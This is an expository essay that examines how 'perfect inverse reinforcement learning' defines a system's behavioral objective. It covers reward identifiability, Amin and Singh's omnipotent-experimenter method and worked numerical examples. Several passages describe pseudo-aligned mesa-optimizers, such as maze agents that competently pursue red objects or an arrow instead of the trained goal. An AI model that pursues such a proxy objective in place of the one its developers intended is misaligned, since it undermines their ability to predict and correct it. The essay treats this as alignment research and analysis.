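# Defining a behavioral objective by perfect inverse reinforcement learning and an experimenter who can run any test

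## Reward functions, inverse reinforcement learning and three kinds of objective

The behavioral objective of an AI system is the objective that its behavior appears to optimize. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, writing about systems whose workings are learned in training rather than programmed by hand. The term describes what a system is after using only what an observer can see it do. The paper formally defines it as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover from the system's behavior, but doesn't specify what would make the inference perfect. In 2021 a commenter in an online discussion proposed filling that gap with an experimenter who can put an agent into any environment and see how it behaves there. Amin and Singh (2016) had already studied this idealized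 observer in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The definition and the proposal both use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to take actions that get a high numerical score.

### Environments, policies and rewards

Amin and Singh define an environment as having four parts: a finite set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition probabilities give the chance that each action moves the agent from any state to any other. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

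The list omits the reward function, which assigns a number to each state, because Amin and Singh treat it as belonging to the agent. This lets them discuss the same agent, with the same rewards, in two different environments. An environment and a reward function together make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard model, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

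In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a row of three rooms and collects the reward of the room it enters. If it walks into an end wall, it stays in the room and collects that room's reward again. The rewards are 1 in room 1, 0 in room 2 and 2 in room 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting in room 1, an agent that keeps going left collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that keeps going right collects nothing on the first step and 2 on every later one, for a discounted total of 18. Going right is therefore better from room 1, and similar sums show that it is also better from rooms 2 and 3. "Always go right" is an optimal policy, which means that no other policy has a higher expected total from any room.

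If the discount factor changes to 0.4 and the rewards stay the same, the two totals from room 1 become about 1.67 and 1.33, so an agent there does best by staying. An observer who saw it stay and concluded that room 1 has the highest reward would be wrong. Behavior depends on both the rewards and the environment, which is the main reason it is difficult to infer rewards from behavior.

Papers differ on what a reward may depend on. In Amin and Singh's paper, it depends on the state alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes it depend on a whole transition (the state, the action and the state that follows) and notes that rewards that depend on the state and action are common in practice. The state-only version is enough for now, although the choice matters a good deal.

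### From behavior back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the calculation backwards. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behavior. The founding result is a test for whether a given policy is optimal under a given reward function, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved for environments with finitely many states. In Amin and Singh's notation, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

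$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

In the formula, $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state, $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that follows the policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the worth of each state, which is the discounted total reward that an agent collects if it starts there and follows the policy, including the reward of the starting state. $P_a$ is the table for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. Multiplying the worths by $P_a$ gives the value of taking $a$ once and then returning to the policy, and multiplying them by $P_\pi$ gives the value of following the policy throughout. The left-hand side subtracts the first value from the second for each state, and the condition is that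 the result is never negative. This means that no single departure from the policy increases the agent's discounted total. By the Bellman equations, from which the theorem follows, a longer series of departures doesn't increase it either.

For IRL one holds the policy fixed and treats $R$ as the unknown. Everything else in the formula is then a known number, so each state and each alternative action yields one linear inequality in the rewards. Suppose an observer has watched the agent in the three rooms, with the discount factor at 0.9, and has seen it go right every time. Writing $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the unknown rewards, the condition comes to:

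- in room 1, $r_1 \le 0.1\,r_2 + 0.9\,r_3$;
- in room 2, $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 \le 1.9\,r_3$;
- in room 3, $r_2 \le r_3$.

(The second is redundant because it follows from the other two.) The reward functions that satisfy all of these inequalities form the consistent set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Each inequality restricts this set to one side of a flat plane in the space of possible rewards. If the rewards also have an upper and a lower limit, the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces.

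This solid can be large even when the observer has seen the complete policy, with no noise and no missing rooms. In the example, if each room's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, the solid fills about 32% of the cube of possible rewards. It contains the true rewards, rescaled to (0.5, 0, 1), but also (0, 0, 1), under which room 1 is worthless, and (0, 0.9, 1), under which room 2 is nearly as good as room 3.

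The reward (0, 0, 0) also satisfies the condition, because setting $R$ to zero makes both sides zero for any policy in any environment. The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, rightly counts this among the "silly" solutions, but no amount of observation can rule it out. The same is true of any reward that is equal in every state. An agent with such a reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behavior is consistent with that reward.

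*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the term "degeneracy" for the fact that many reward functions explain the same behavior, and it proposes a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that maximizes the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, with a penalty on large rewards so that most states have a reward of zero. The problem can then be solved by linear programming. But the rule provides no evidence that the agent has the chosen reward function rather than another that also explains its behavior, which is what an observer needs to know to identify the agent's objective.

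Amin and Singh instead collect more behavior from the same agent in other environments. They call an environment together with the policy seen in it an experiment. The set of rewards consistent with several experiments is the overlap of the individual sets, so adding experiments can shrink it but never enlarge it. Researchers still use this set, now usually calling it the "feasible reward set". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds it from several imperfect demonstrators in one fixed environment, with a declared limit on how far from optimal each may be. Each demonstrator again adds a linear constraint.

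A grid world from Amin and Singh's paper illustrates what another environment can add. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and walls block some moves. From every starting square, it takes a shortest path to a square labeled x and stops there. One explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. Another is that a second square, y, also carries a reward, though a smaller one than x, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit the same policy, so analyzing this maze alone can't separate them.

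Moving the walls separates them. In a second maze, the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which allows a rough comparison of the two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), an agent that prefers settling on y after 4 steps to settling on x after 11 must have a reward at y of at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of its reward at x. The original maze gives an upper limit, because an agent standing on y there leaves it for x. Amin and Singh distinguish experimental ambiguity, which further experiments can resolve, from representational ambiguity, such as the all-zero reward, which no experiment can resolve.

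### What training selects for, what a model searches for, and what its behavior fits

All of this assumes an agent that has a reward function and acts optimally on it. A trained neural network may not satisfy that assumption, so Hubinger and colleagues gave separate names to several things that people loosely call its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word optimizer for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters for ones that do well. The criterion it uses to select them is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected total reward. The network that training finds may itself be an optimizer, for instance one that predicts the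 results of various plans and picks the most promising. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* meaning "below", as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it uses to pick is its mesa-objective. The definition of the third kind, the behavioral objective, does not refer to search or training.

The relation between base objective and mesa-objective has a compact form in their paper, on the assumption that the network acts optimally on its own objective:

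$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce. The network selects its policy according to the mesa-objective, and training selects the network according to how that policy scores on the base objective. Since training evaluates only the policy, two networks with different mesa-objectives but the same policy on the training data score equally well.

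Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, this is equivalent to an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may head for a door or, just as competently, for a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second outcome pseudo-alignment because the mesa-objective matches the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

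The doors pose the same problem as x and y. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" are both in the consistent set of every training maze, and a thousand more mazes with red doors would rule out neither. If the agent searches for red things, its mesa-objective is "reach red things", both during and after training. Its behavioral objective, however, depends on which mazes count as evidence. Both descriptions fit its behavior in the training mazes, but only "reach red things" still fits if the blue-door maze is included. Any definition based on perfect inference from behavior must therefore specify which environments the behavior comes from.

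A second example in the paper, with a button and a lamp, distinguishes what training rewards from what can be inferred from the resulting behavior. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else does. The base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press as often as they can, so their behavior is identical. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so someone with the record of rewards could work out what training was selecting for, but not which of the two agents it had produced.

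Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as "determined entirely by [the mesa-optimizer's] internal workings", so one would look for it by examining the algorithm that the network runs. The behavioral objective depends only on behavior, and two systems that act alike in every relevant environment share it even if they have nothing in common internally. A system can therefore have a behavioral objective without having a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which runs no search but whose behavior trivially optimizes an objective that assigns 1 to doing what the cap does and 0 to anything else.

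*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The proof gives −1 to every action the policy never takes, which makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one. This construction needs rewards that depend on actions. In the three rooms, if rewards depend only on the room, the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2, left in room 3" is optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward. Either way the observer learns nothing useful, and Hubinger and colleagues grant that the bottle cap's objective is neither interesting nor useful to know. They expect a behavioral objective to be meaningful mainly when a mesa-optimizer produces it.

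Even a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective can differ from its mesa-objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. The robot cleans well, and it will keep cleaning until it corrects that belief. Ng and Russell's form of inverse reinforcement learning takes the true transition probabilities as given and assumes that the agent acts optimally under them. Applied to this robot, it would more naturally infer a reward for clean floors than the objective the robot is using.

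## What "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" was meant to say

The cleaning robot's behavioral objective could be clean floors or less stuff in existence, depending on what "perfect" covers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) used the phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" a year before Hubinger and colleagues did, but for a narrower purpose, to describe what happens when an agent's training goes wrong.

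### The reward-result gap

Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks with no score, such as answering email or running a business. In their scheme, a user gives feedback on what the agent does, a "reward model" learns the user's intentions from the feedback, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. One advantage, they claim, is that this separates the agent's objective from its behavior, so anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for.

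That is only true if training succeeds. The last of the five challenges that Leike and colleagues list, the reward-result gap, covers the case where it doesn't. The gap exists when the reward model differs from the reward function that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover from the agent's policy, which they describe as the one the agent "seems to be optimizing". They say this can happen because rewards are too sparse, badly shaped or of the wrong order of magnitude, because training stalls, because the agent explores too little, or because conditions change after training. Even an agent that is provably Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best use of what it has seen so far, may never reach the optimal policy because it never tries the right things. They add that the reward model may have to compensate for an agent's particular shortcomings as well as capture what people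 want.

So the passage specifies the agent's policy, rather than a sample of its actions, as the input and one reward function as the output. For the method it cites Ng and Russell, who posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior" in a Markov decision process. Read strictly, the citation means that the inference treats the agent as optimal. But Ng and Russell's test fits poorly here because it is for an agent that knows which state it is in. The agents that Leike and colleagues describe observe only part of their environment, and their policies depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The test also yields a set of reward functions, while the definition of the gap needs a single one.

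How much that matters shows up in the three rooms, where the rewards were 1, 0 and 2 and the discount factor 0.9. Suppose training has gone perfectly and the agent always goes right. To pick one reward function from the consistent set, take the rule that Ng and Russell proposed, which favors a wide margin between the chosen action and the alternative. The three margins add up to

$$3.8\,r_3 - 1.8\,r_2 - 2\,r_1.$$

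With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, this is largest at (0, 0, 1), and the penalty on large rewards doesn't change that answer unless it is heavy enough to push every reward to zero. The agent's real rewards, on the same scale, are (0.5, 0, 1). Read literally, the definition therefore implies a reward-result gap, although nothing went wrong in training. The difference can also change behavior. At a discount factor of 0.4, an agent with the real rewards stays in room 1, while one with the recovered rewards leaves it.

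Now suppose that the agent found the reward in room 1 early, never explored as far as room 3, and learned to go left everywhere. Inference that assumes optimality rules out the real rewards, because "always go left" is optimal only if $r_3 \le 0.1\,r_2 + 0.9\,r_1$, and 2 is greater than 0.9. So the gap appears, as Leike and colleagues would want. A method that allowed for poor exploration might recover (1, 0, 2) correctly, but it would then report no gap while the agent stayed in the wrong room. For their purpose, the inference therefore has to treat the agent's mistakes as preferences. That makes sense for detecting any departure of behavior from the reward, whatever the reason, but it is less obviously right for defining what a system is after.

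### From an alarm to a definition

Hubinger and colleagues used the phrase to define the behavioral objective as the recovered reward function. Their base objective corresponds to the reward model in Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper. A misaligned mesa-optimizer produces one kind of reward-result gap, because its mesa-objective differs from the base objective and drives its behavior, so its behavioral objective differs from the base objective too. Most of the causes that Leike and colleagues list make an agent bad at its task, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with an agent that competently pursues a different objective.

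They also describe the gap as a difference between what a learned algorithm "is observed to be doing" and what its programmers want, which is looser than either paper's definition. Programmers can choose a base objective that fails to capture what they want. An agent could then match the base objective perfectly, with no reward-result gap, and still do something the programmers dislike. The paper itself distinguishes outer alignment (matching the base objective to the programmers' goal) from inner alignment (matching the mesa-objective to the base objective).

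In another footnote, the authors refer the reader to page 6 of the 2018 paper for the formal construction of the bottle cap's objective, probably meaning a short existence proof there. Leike and colleagues take $H$ to be the set of all histories in which an agent behaves as it should, and define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. Any optimal policy for that reward function then produces histories from $H$, provided that $H$ is not empty. If $H$ contains the histories of a bottle cap, the agent is rewarded for behaving like a bottle cap. This reward depends on the whole history, while Ng and Russell's depends on the current state alone. The works cited for the definition therefore use two very different classes of reward function, and the choice between them determines whether "perfect" inference can explain every possible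 behavior.

### The case for keeping it

The term "behavioral objective" is still useful. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. After training, it meets larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, reach the end, or go efficiently to the arrow. The last outcome is the worrying one, because the model has kept its skill and is using it for something nobody asked for. Describing that outcome requires naming what the model is skilled at. This can't be the base objective, because the model fails at it, and naming a mesa-objective would mean guessing about internals that nobody has examined. "It behaves as if it wants to reach the arrow" is a claim about behavior, so an observer can check it by moving the arrow.

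The definition also covers systems that run no search. One commenter on the 2019 paper argued that the behavioral objective could be enough for most purposes without the mesa-objective. A network that has learned to play a video game by estimating the value of each move acts as if it were optimizing the score, much as a tree acts as if it were optimizing the sunlight on its leaves, and an observer can use either description to predict behavior. A mesa-objective may be less useful for prediction, because an agent that plans with a learned model of the world will plan badly wherever that model is wrong, and an observer can't predict from its goal what it will do there.

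One of the paper's authors replied that this last example counts in favor of looking inside. An observer who knows that a system chooses actions by evaluating some quantity can expect trouble wherever the evaluation diverges from the rest of the system. A description that merely fits past behavior can't be used to predict when it will stop fitting. Hubinger gave a different reason in the AXRP interview. He saw nothing necessarily wrong with a behavioral view of optimization, but he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which depends on which internal structures training favors among those that behave alike. Both replies are persuasive reasons to have a mesa-objective as well, but not to give up a word for what the behavior looks like from outside.

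### Definitions that lean on the phrase

Hubinger later gave the behavioral objective a much heavier load, in a set of definitions meant to clear up confusion about inner and outer alignment. An agent is aligned, in the sense he called impact alignment, if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Three further terms use the behavioral objective:

- An agent is intent aligned if pursuing its behavioral objective optimally would involve no actions of that kind.
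- It is objective robust if the same optimal pursuit would also do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective it was trained on.
- It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective even in conditions unlike those of training.

Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment, and intent alignment together with capability robustness gives impact alignment. For mesa-optimizers, inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness. If this argument works, it divides the problem of building a safe system into parts that people can work on separately. Every step except the definition of impact alignment depends on the behavioral objective.

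An earlier wording relied less on perfect inverse reinforcement learning. It defined an agent as intent aligned if its behavioral objective was outer aligned, and an objective as outer aligned if the models that perform optimally on it were intent aligned. A reader pointed out that these definitions were circular. Hubinger fixed this by referring instead to the optimal policy for the behavioral objective, which he explained as how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes. For a "somewhat more rigorous" picture, he suggested perfect inverse reinforcement learning in the limit of infinite data.

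Adding infinite data to the 2018 and 2019 wording removes errors that come from watching the agent for too short a time, but it doesn't specify where the data comes from. If all of it comes from mazes with red doors, "reach doors" and "reach red things" fit the data equally well, and the agent may be intent aligned under one objective but not the other.

Another reader tested the argument on the case of an AI researcher who means well but is unwittingly building a dangerous system. Intuitively, the researcher has good intentions and makes a catastrophic mistake. By Hubinger's argument, a well-intentioned agent that still does harm must lack capability robustness, and the reader could not tell in what sense this researcher lacked it. The case has the same structure as the cleaning robot's. If perfect inference assumes that the researcher has true beliefs about the system, the researcher will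 appear to want the catastrophe, or at least not to mind it. If it allows for false beliefs, it can recover the good intention, and the harm counts as a failure of capability. Hubinger describes the optimal policy as behavior without mistakes, which suggests that he wanted inference that allows for false beliefs, but the reward-result gap needs the other kind.

A later forum post on terminology repeated the definition, including the word "formally", as part of what it called the objective-focused approach to alignment, and then raised a dilemma. If the behavioral objective is inferred from a finite number of observations, many objectives fit them, and the term doesn't help predict what the model will do next. If it is inferred from the model's behavior in every possible situation, anyone who knows the objective already knows whether the model is safe and doesn't need the objective. The post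 also raised the question of how a model could do badly at an objective inferred on the assumption that it does well. In the post's alternative, the generalization-focused approach, researchers study directly whether a model will behave acceptably in unfamiliar conditions, and refer to objectives only where that helps answer the question.

The half of the dilemma about finite observations is hard to escape, but the other half is weaker than it looks. Nobody could read a complete list of what a model would do in every situation, whereas "it goes to red things" is short enough to check and act on. This defense requires inference that prefers short descriptions, though, and the definition doesn't mention that preference.

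### What the definition leaves open

The most direct criticism came from a reader of the 2019 paper, who called the definition extremely far from formal. The reader asked whether perfect inverse reinforcement learning assumes a perfectly optimal agent or allows for biases, how to determine the action space, and how to break ties between reward functions that do equally well on the training data. The reader acknowledged that definitions are hard and said the main trouble was the phrase "more formally", which made the passage sound more precise than it was. A reply on the authors' behalf fully agreed, saying they had probably not meant to put "more formally" there. The glossary at the end of the paper uses the stronger word "Formally", and later discussions copied the definition from there.

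The reader's criticism can be taken further. A method that always returned a reward equal in every state would never contradict an observation. If rewards may depend on actions or histories, neither would a method that always returned a reward for doing whatever the system does. The phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" doesn't rule out either method, and with the first, every system would have the same behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues knew that behavior underdetermines reward, and in their discussion of related work they point to Amin and Singh's experiments across several environments as a possible remedy. But they do not connect this to their own definition, which refers to "the objective" that perfect inference recovers.

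It is fairer to call the definition incomplete than empty. It has blanks, and each way of filling them gives a definite notion. There are at least five:

- The class of rewards. A reward may depend on the state, on the action as well, or on the whole history. The wider the class, the more behavior it can explain, up to the point where it explains everything.
- The model of the agent. The observer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into behavior, including what the agent believes and what mistakes it makes. Results depend heavily on this assumption. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) presents conditions under which each of the standard assumptions can be wrong without spoiling the answer. An inference can be flawless in its logic and still fail them.
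- The environments. This includes the range of situations in which the observer sees the agent and also the list of states and actions. A robot's actions could be motor currents or errands, and a preference that makes sense of its errands may not make sense of its motor currents.
- The form of the observations. An observer may have the full policy or only a record of what happened. An agent that starts in room 3 and always goes right never leaves room 3, so a record of its moves shows nothing about what it would do in rooms 1 and 2.
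- The rule for ties. The result may be one reward function, the whole consistent set, or a probability for each member of it. If it is one, something other than behavior has to select it.

Filling most of these blanks is not difficult in itself. Two years before the 2019 paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) described an idealization called exact-inference IRL, in which the observer holds a list of candidate objectives and strikes out every one under which the observed behavior would not have been the best possible. Each candidate $\theta$ is a list of weights on features of a trajectory, which is the path the agent takes. Writing $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a trajectory $\xi$, a candidate survives if

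$$\theta^\top \phi(\xi_{\text{observed}}) \ge \theta^\top \phi(\xi) \quad \text{for every alternative trajectory } \xi.$$

An observer who began with no preference among the candidates then gives equal probability to all the survivors. So the rewards are weighted sums of known features, the agent is optimal, the observations are trajectories, and ties are left unbroken. Which candidates survive still depends on which environments the trajectories come from. The paper treats this setup as a starting point and notes a drawback: the observer has to judge perfectly whether a trajectory is the best of all those available. That ability is easier to assume in a definition's imaginary observer than to require of a person working with a robot.

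Nobody seems to have settled since on what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" means in the 2019 definition. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, posted in May 2021, the forum writer abramdemski credited the 2019 paper with "semi-formal definitions" and planned a longer document to state the problem formally. Technical work on inverse reinforcement learning has mostly focused instead on measuring how much ambiguity remains under given assumptions and how much harm a wrong assumption does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed". That is tolerable for many uses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone who wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need the demonstrator's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help the machine to imitate. But the ambiguity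 does matter to someone who wants to know what a trained system will do in a new environment.

The 2021 commenter who turned to Amin and Singh also noticed that, as far as they knew, the only source for "perfect IRL" was the reward-modeling paper, which introduces the term without defining it. The term left open which environments to use, and the omnipotent experimenter was a proposal to use all of them.

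## What an experimenter who can build any environment can recover

The omnipotent experimenter in Amin and Singh's paper has a fixed list of states and a fixed list of actions, and can connect them in any way. One action can carry the agent straight from a corner of a maze to the opposite corner, or send it to one of two rooms on a coin toss. The experimenter sees the agent's full policy in each environment. The paper motivates this setup with experiments that have practical limits. A psychologist can rearrange a maze to learn what drives a mouse, and someone studying a driver can ask for a drive over different terrain.

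Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment can work out the agent's reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from its units and zero point, as long as the rewards are not all equal. The experimenter needs surprisingly few environments to do this. To state the result precisely, we need a rule for when two reward functions count as the same.

### Rewards that differ only in their units

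Two reward functions on the same states are behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Amin and Singh regard such functions as two descriptions of the same incentives. Their example is an agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and another with the same rewards shifted and rescaled to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). No environment makes these two agents act differently, so neither set of rewards is more "true" than the other.

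The proof that units don't matter is short. Multiply every reward by a positive number $\alpha$ and then add a constant $c$ to each. A policy that used to collect an expected discounted total of $V$ from some starting state now collects

$$\alpha V + c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \alpha V + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because the agent gets $c$ at each step wherever it goes. Multiplying all the totals by the same positive number doesn't change their order either, so whichever policy was best before is still best. (A negative $\alpha$ would reverse the order, and $\alpha = 0$ would make all policies equal.) Amin and Singh prove the same thing from Ng and Russell's inequality, in which the constant cancels and the positive factor $\alpha$ doesn't change the sign.

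Since each reward function has infinitely many equivalents, it is convenient to pick one to stand for them all. The canonical form of a reward function that isn't constant is

$$\frac{R - \min R}{\max R - \min R},$$

which gives the worst state 0 and the best state 1. The rescaled rewards used earlier for the three rooms, (0.5, 0, 1), were already in this form. A constant reward function has all zeros as its canonical form.

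It remains to show that nothing else is equivalent, or in other words that two reward functions with different canonical forms lead to different behavior somewhere. The easy case is where one of them is constant, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal everywhere and other rewards don't. Now suppose that neither is constant and that they disagree about which states are worst. Some state $s$ is worst under the first function but not under the second, which has its own worst state $t$. Build an environment in which one action always leads to $s$ and the other always leads to $t$. Under the second function, the only optimal policy is to go to $s$ every time. Under the first, going to $t$ is at least as good, so that policy can't be the only optimal one. A disagreement about the best states works the same way. (The paper's proof has a misprint in this case, "< 0" for "< 1", which does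 no damage.)

If the two functions agree on the best and worst states, they must disagree about the value of some other state, which might be 0.3 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The experimenter can then build an environment in which one action leads to that state and the other leads to the best state with probability 0.45 and to the worst state otherwise. An agent with the first reward function always gambles, and an agent with the second never does. The experimenter can also use a series of similar gambles to measure an unknown reward.

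### The reward that fits everything

No experiment can rule out one rival explanation, a reward that is the same in every state, which Amin and Singh call trivial. It fits any behavior in any single environment, so it also fits the behavior in all of them together. Amin and Singh class it, along with the choice of units, as representational unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that further experiments can remove, as moving the walls did for squares x and y.

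No method can be guaranteed to recognize an agent with the trivial reward without being wrong about some other agent. An agent with the trivial reward is indifferent to what it does, so it may happen to act exactly like one that wants to be in room 3. A method that always recognized the indifferent agent would have to return "trivial" for this behavior, and it would then be wrong about the agent that wants room 3.

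In Amin and Singh's definition, a method identifies the reward if, for every agent whose rewards are not all equal, it returns a reward function behaviorally equivalent to the agent's own. For an indifferent agent, whose rewards are all equal, the method may return anything. In their approximate version, a method $\epsilon$-identifies the reward if the estimated and true rewards, both in canonical form, differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state.

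This is a sensible way around the problem, but the experimenter then learns only that if the agent cares about anything, it has this reward function. The experimenter needs some other reason to believe that the agent does care about something. Amin and Singh remark that in practice one usually has that belief already, which is reasonable for a mouse. No behavior can prove that a reward is nontrivial, though behavior can sometimes prove that it is trivial, as the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2, left in room 3" does.

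### Pairs first, then gambles

The method needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the extra ones duplicates of the first two. The method has two stages, and in the first the experimenter finds the best and worst states.

To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each, one to stay and one to move to the partner state. An agent that stays in state $s$ forever collects a total of $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and one that moves to the partner $s'$ and stays there collects $R(s')/(1-\gamma)$. Alternating between the two can't earn more than staying in the better one. So if the agent stays in $s$, then $R(s) \ge R(s')$, and if it leaves, then $R(s) \le R(s')$, whatever the discount factor. If the rewards are equal, either action is optimal and either state can advance.

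The agent can't move from one pair to another, so the comparisons don't interfere and can all run in one environment. With $d$ states, the first experiment makes $d/2$ comparisons. The more rewarding state of each pair advances to the next environment and is paired again, as in a knockout tournament, and after about $\log_2 d$ rounds only the best state is left. A second tournament, in which the less rewarding state of each pair advances, finds the worst state.

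In the second stage, the experimenter makes the best and worst states inescapable: an agent that enters either one stays there forever. In each of the other states, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. (Amin and Singh write $\alpha$ for the chance of the worst state, so their $\alpha$ is $1-p$ here.) The expected totals are

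$$\text{stay: } \frac{R(s)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{gamble: } \frac{p\,R_{\max} + (1-p)\,R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Both totals have the same denominator, so the discount factor cancels and the agent compares $R(s)$ with the average reward of the gamble. In canonical form, where $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $R_{\min}$ is 0, it gambles if $p$ is greater than $R(s)$ and stays if $p$ is less. Delaying the gamble doesn't help, because an agent that stays for a while and gambles later gets a weighted average of the two totals, which is never more than the larger one.

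In the earlier maze, comparing x with y required the discount factor because the agent would reach one sooner than the other. Here both options start giving reward at the next step and continue at a steady average rate, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the agent's discount factor, although it is formally part of the environment.

From each choice, the experimenter learns whether the reward is above or below $p$. The experimenter starts with $p = 0.5$ and then sets $p$ to the middle of the remaining range, so each choice halves the range. The gambles lead only to the best and worst states, not to any state still being measured, so each of the other $d-2$ states can have its own gamble, with its own $p$, in the same environment. One experiment therefore halves the range for all of them at once. The number of halvings depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of states.

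The two tournaments take about $2\log_2 d$ experiments and the halving takes about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$, so the total grows in proportion to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For a million states and an accuracy of 0.001, the tournaments take 40 experiments and the halving takes 9, if the experimenter reports the middle of each final range.

That small number is a little misleading, because each experiment is enormous. The experimenter has to build a million-state environment and read off what the agent would do in every state. When the agent has two options, its policy contains one yes-or-no answer per state, and no single answer can be guaranteed to do more than halve the range. The method is efficient because nearly every state gives a useful answer in each experiment.

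### Four states worked through

If four states have rewards 1, 6, 3 and 2, subtracting 1 and dividing by 5 gives the canonical form 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The experimenter knows none of these numbers.

In experiment 1, the experimenter pairs state 1 with state 2, and state 3 with state 4. The agent moves from 1 to 2 and stays in 2, and it moves from 4 to 3 and stays in 3. In experiment 2, the experimenter pairs the winners, 2 and 3, and also the losers, 1 and 4, so the second tournament doesn't have to be run separately. The agent moves from 3 to 2 and stays in 2, so state 2 is the best. It moves from 1 to 4 and stays in 4, so state 1 is the worst.

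The gambles begin with experiment 3. State 2 is now the prize and state 1 the penalty.

| Experiment | Chance of the prize, state 3 | Agent's choice | Range left for state 3 | Chance of the prize, state 4 | Agent's choice | Range left for state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | stay | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.125 | stay | 0.125 to 0.25 |
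| 6 | 0.4375 | gamble | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.1875 | stay | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

In the agent's own units, the first gamble is worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3.5$ per step on average, which is more than the 3 the agent gets in state 3 and the 2 it gets in state 4. In experiment 4 the gamble is worth 2.25, which is less than 3 but more than 2, so the agent now stays in state 3 and gambles in state 4. The two searches differ from then on.

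After six experiments, the experimenter takes the midpoints of the two ranges and estimates the canonical form as about (0, 1, 0.406, 0.219). The true canonical form is (0, 1, 0.4, 0.2). Each range is 0.0625 wide, so neither midpoint can be off by more than about 0.031, and every further experiment halves that limit.

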